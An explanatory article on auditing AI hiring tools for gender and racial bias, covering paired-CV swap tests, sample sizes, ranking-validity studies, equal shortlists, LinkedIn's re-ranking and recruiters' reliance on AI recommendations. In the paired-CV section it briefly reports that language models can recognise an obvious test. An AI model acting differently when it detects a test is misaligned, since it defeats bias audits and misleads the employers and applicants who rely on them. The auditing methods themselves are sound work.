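A paired-CV test gives the model two applications that differ only in gender signals. The employer takes old applications for the job, makes a man's and a woman's version of each, and runs them through the model with the same prompt and cut-off it uses for real applicants. The employer then counts the pairs in which the model selected only one version.

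Suppose the model selects only the man in 40 of 1,000 pairs and only the woman in 20. The selection-rate gap is 2 percentage points. If gender made no difference, those 60 pairs would usually divide roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen by chance a little over 1% of the time.

The test should use several names for each gender, because a model may react to one particular name. It should also run some identical CVs twice. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and the employer needs to know how many split pairs come from that alone.

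Swap tests can also change signals other than names. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models equally qualified candidates and signalled gender and race either through names or openly, for example with an award from a professional association for women. The models generally did worse at treating the candidates as equal when the signal was open.

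A model can pass a paired-CV test and still disadvantage women. The blind model in the career-gap example would score Emma's and James's otherwise identical CVs the same, but women would still score lower on average because more of them had gaps. A model that sees only scrubbed CVs passes almost automatically. Language models can also recognise an obvious test, as Vohra and Ravikiran found, so sending each version separately is safer.

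### Gaps among real applicants

The second check measures the selection-rate gap and the qualified-candidate gap among actual applicants. The employer should look for gaps in both directions, since a remedy can overcorrect. At employer B, for example, independence reweighting turned equal treatment of qualified applicants into an advantage for women.

The check should also measure each job separately, since pooled figures can hide a gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* did this with pymetrics' recommendations and found that 30% of the Black applicants had applied to at least one position where the recommendations failed the four-fifths rule for their group, HR Dive reports.

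The difficulty is that a single job rarely has enough applicants. A standard formula gives the number of people of each gender that an employer needs to detect a difference between two selection rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the model selects 36% of men and 34% of women, the numerator is 7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.2244) = 3.57 and the denominator is 0.02² = 0.0004, so the employer needs about 9,000 applicants of each gender.

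| Men selected | Women selected | Applicants needed of each gender |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 34% | about 8,900 |
| 36% | 31% | about 1,400 |
| 36% | 28.8% (exactly four-fifths) | about 660 |
| 36% | 26% | about 330 |

Nine of the 13 language models that Gao and colleagues tested had gaps of less than one point, which the test could measure only because it used 48,048 pairs. An employer with 100 applicants of each gender could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more. If it selected 36 men and 34 women, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in men's favour to 11 in women's. The employer could accurately report "no significant gap", but that would be weak evidence that no gap exists.

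Paired tests need far fewer cases because the two versions share the same work history. If 4% of pairs favour the man and 2% the woman, about 1,200 pairs are enough to detect the difference, and the employer can make as many as it likes. For real applicants, it can combine several hiring rounds for one job or average the gaps across many jobs, but an average will hide gaps that run in opposite directions. If the employer instead tests 40 jobs separately and none has a real gap, about two will still look biased by chance.

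The qualified-candidate gap is harder to measure because the employer doesn't know how many qualified people the model rejected. The employer can estimate the gap by giving a work-sample test to the shortlist and to a random sample of the rejected applicants. If 1,000 men and 400 women apply and the model shortlists a quarter of each, there is no selection-rate gap.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
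| Shortlisted | 250 | 100 |
| Shortlisted and passed the test | 150 | 60 |
| Rejected | 750 | 300 |
| Passed, out of 50 rejected people tested | 5 | 10 |
| Estimated qualified people among the rejected | 75 | 60 |
| Share of qualified people shortlisted | 67% | 50% |

The model seems to miss a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. But with only 50 people in each sample, the true share it finds could be from about 48% to 82% for men and 38% to 64% for women. The employer would need to test more people before acting on this, and some rejected applicants will decline to take a test.

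### Whether better candidates still rank higher

A model that chose applicants at random would pass both previous checks, so the employer must also test whether the model still tends to select stronger candidates, especially after a remedy that may have removed information about skill.

Castleman and colleagues built pairs of CVs in which one candidate is better qualified than the other. They collected 186 job adverts in 25 categories and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. They then generated a basic CV that met exactly the required ones. To make a better candidate they added one, two or three preferred qualifications, and to make a worse one they removed one, two or three required ones. One candidate in each pair therefore has all the other's qualifications and at least one more, so the ranking doesn't depend on a recruiter's opinion. Because the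 CVs are new, the models can't have seen them in training.

Nine language models compared the pairs and could pick either candidate or neither. Picking one of the two at random would be right half the time. In the table below, the first two columns of figures average the results for CVs written by Claude and by Gemini, and the last column covers software engineering jobs.

| Model | Picked the better CV, one qualification apart | Picked the better CV, three apart | Called equal CVs equal |
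|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% |

The models' mistakes were mostly refusals to choose. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker CV in 65% of its errors. A refusal does little harm if a person then reads both CVs.

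Gender and race seem to have mattered mainly as a tie-breaker between equally good candidates. When these were signalled openly, the models wrongly preferred a white man to his equal 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for candidates from the other groups. When the models had to choose, they generally picked white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. When one candidate was better, the models overrated weaker candidates from each group at similar rates. A tie-breaking preference still matters where hundreds of similar people apply.

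These scores are probably too high. On real, anonymised CVs from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by 9 points on average, and refusals rose by 10. The method also only compares people when one has all the other's qualifications. It can't show whether a model is right to prefer five years' experience to a better degree, or whether its preferred candidates do the job well. Castleman and colleagues call good results necessary but not sufficient. Newer models have come out since, so an employer should test the one it uses.

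An employer can use the same kind of pairs before and after applying a remedy. Some pairs should compare two women and others two men, because men's and women's totals would not reveal a change like the one in Lipton and colleagues' hair-length example, where the blind method moved short-haired women below less experienced people. If a remedy makes the model worse at ranking people of the same gender, it has probably removed or distorted job-relevant information. Some reordering is welcome, however, if the old model ranked women lower for something irrelevant to the job.

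### Why an equal shortlist may not change who gets hired

A shortlist with equal numbers of men and women can lead to the same hires as before, even if the hiring manager is unbiased. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for ten jobs, and a model ranks seven men and three women in the top ten. It then shortlists the ten best men and the ten best women. If the manager judges people exactly as the model does, she hires the same seven men and three women as she would from an ordinary shortlist. The other seven women are on the list because the model used a lower cut-off for women, and they lose to higher-ranked men. If her criteria have nothing to do with the model's, the women on the list look as good to her as the men, and she hires about five of them.

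Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023), in *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints*, identified three conditions that decide how much an equal shortlist helps: how far the model and the manager agree, how many people apply, and whether the model predicts equally well for both genders. Their simplest case has one job and a shortlist of the best man and the best woman. Under their assumptions, the woman's chance of getting the job works out as

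P(woman hired) = θ²p + θ(1 − θ)[a/(a + 1) + 1/(b + 1)] + (1 − θ)²/2

In this formula, θ measures agreement between the model and the manager on a scale from 0 to 1, p is women's share of the applicants, and a and b are the numbers of women and men who apply.

| Applicants | No agreement (θ = 0) | Partial agreement (θ = 0.5) | Full agreement (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 women, 7 men | 50% | 42% | 30% |
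| 30 women, 70 men | 50% | 45% | 30% |

More applicants help because the best woman and the best man are then closer in quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best of 3 women averages 0.75 and the best of 7 men 0.88. With 30 women and 70 men, the averages are 0.97 and 0.99, and the manager's own judgement can easily outweigh such a small difference.

The third condition connects the shortlist to the training data. If θ is 0.5 for men but the model's scores for women are worthless, it shortlists a woman roughly at random. With ten applicants, her chance of being hired drops from 42% to 31%, about what it would have been with no rule at all. Training a model on too few women can therefore undermine an equal shortlist, and better data on women would make it more useful.

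In a later version, *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) applied the theory to 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology firms. They trained one model to imitate the firms' screeners and another to imitate the hiring managers at the first interview, then estimated what would happen if the shortlist had to be half women, a rule none of the firms had. The results cover jobs for which fewer than half the applicants were women.

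| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women after the first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Customer service and accounts | 38% | 50% | 47% |

The rule helped, but women's share fell again at the next stage, even though the calculation assumed that managers treated men and women alike. An employer that saw this fall might wrongly blame its managers. A fairer test is to compare how often managers pass men and women with similar screening scores.

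The managers met the candidates, but the model imitating them read only the CVs, so it may overstate how closely managers agree with screeners. In that case an equal shortlist would help more than the table suggests. It could also help less, because Parasurama and Ipeirotis assume that managers don't change their behaviour when a diversity rule comes in. They cite research in which affirmative action led people to doubt the ability of those it was meant to help. Their 2023 paper also describes how Facebook gave recruiters extra points for hiring diverse candidates but gave no such incentive to the managers who made the decisions. Many of the candidates got no offer, and recruiters went back to their old habits.

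Parasurama and Ipeirotis instead propose using one model to predict candidates' quality and another to predict the manager's opinion of them. The shortlist is drawn from the candidates with high predicted quality, so that the manager is likely to rate the men and women on it similarly. In simulations of seven designs, this design led to the most women being hired, with little loss of quality. Requiring the same selection rate for men and women slightly reduced women's share of hires, because screeners at these firms had been passing women more often than men. Another option is to use adversarial training to teach a model to predict job performance while hiding the manager's opinion, much as other adversarial models hide gender.

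Nobody appears to have tried the design in real hiring, and managers may dislike a tool built to disagree with them. Candidate quality in the simulations was partly artificial because the firms' data didn't include job performance. The design also uses separate cut-offs to choose equal numbers of men and women, which carries a high legal risk in the US, even though Parasurama and Ipeirotis distinguish it from a hiring quota.

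### LinkedIn's re-ranking by gender

LinkedIn applied a related idea in its search tool for recruiters. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), its recommendation software ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply or to answer a recruiter, and it ended up referring more men because men are often more aggressive in seeking new jobs. LinkedIn added a second program to correct the first one's results.

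*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes LinkedIn's correction, which aimed for a proportional list rather than an equal one. If women make up 40% of the people who match a search, the program reorders the results so that there are two women in the top 5, four in the top 10 and ten in the top 25. It compares scores only among people of the same gender. When one gender is behind its target, the program adds the highest-scoring remaining person of that gender.

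In an online experiment, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant change in business measures, and LinkedIn extended the program to all users of its Recruiter product. On average, the most under-represented gender's share of the top 100 places rose from about 77% to about 99% of its expected share. But Parasurama and Ipeirotis point out that it is unclear whether the women received more messages or interviews as a result. The theory of equal shortlists suggests that some of the benefit would have disappeared if recruiters judged candidates by the same criteria as LinkedIn's score.

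The program may no longer be in use, at least in its 2019 form. The 2019 rule should have kept the number of women within one of its target at every position. But Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, collected about 26,000 candidates from searches run between December 2024 and May 2025. In nearly every search for which they could estimate the full pool, women had less than their share of the top 25 places. The difference had mostly vanished by about the 75th place, but recruiters start at the top and may never get that far.

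This is strong evidence of a change but not proof. The researchers used a cheaper version of the product that shows only people within the account holder's extended network, and they inferred gender from first names, a method that agreed with a manual check 95% of the time. LinkedIn's more recent publications emphasise corrections that don't need demographic data, with cautious use of such data where it is justified. They also describe "diversity nudges", which alert recruiters when a group is under-represented and suggest changes to the search, but Behzad and colleagues never saw one.

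### When recruiters see the recommendation

Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch a biased model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 people recruited online, who completed 1,526 usable screening tasks. Each task showed five candidates for a job. Four were similarly qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants had four minutes to choose three people, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI.

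Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, people did too, closely matching its rates if the bias was moderate and choosing the recommended group up to about 90% of the time if it was extreme. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant were influenced in some conditions. People who took a test of unconscious associations before choosing selected candidates who went against racial stereotypes 13% more often, but the effect was not consistent enough for the individual comparisons to be significant.

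All the candidates had men's names, so the experiment tested race and not gender. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and nothing depended on their choices. They also had to choose quickly between nearly equal candidates, which would make anyone more likely to follow a suggestion. The results for gender could differ, since in laboratory work cited by Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2023), showing people more candidates of one gender corrected bias in some jobs but made no difference in strongly gendered ones, such as nanny.

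Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the AI's recommendations, while Parasurama and Ipeirotis' simulated managers partly undid its choices. The results are compatible because the participants saw the recommendations, whereas the simulated managers judged everyone on the list for themselves. An employer could therefore hide the model's scores from interviewers until they have recorded their own. This would stop a biased score from influencing interviewers directly, and keeping their judgement independent of the model's could make an equal shortlist more effective.

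An employer can test whether the scores influence its recruiters by showing the scores for a random half of applications and comparing the gender gaps in the two halves. In Parasurama and Ipeirotis' data, though, an average job had 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the first screening, 7 passed the first interview and 2 received offers. Unless the difference in offers were very large, a firm would need to combine results from hundreds of jobs to detect it.
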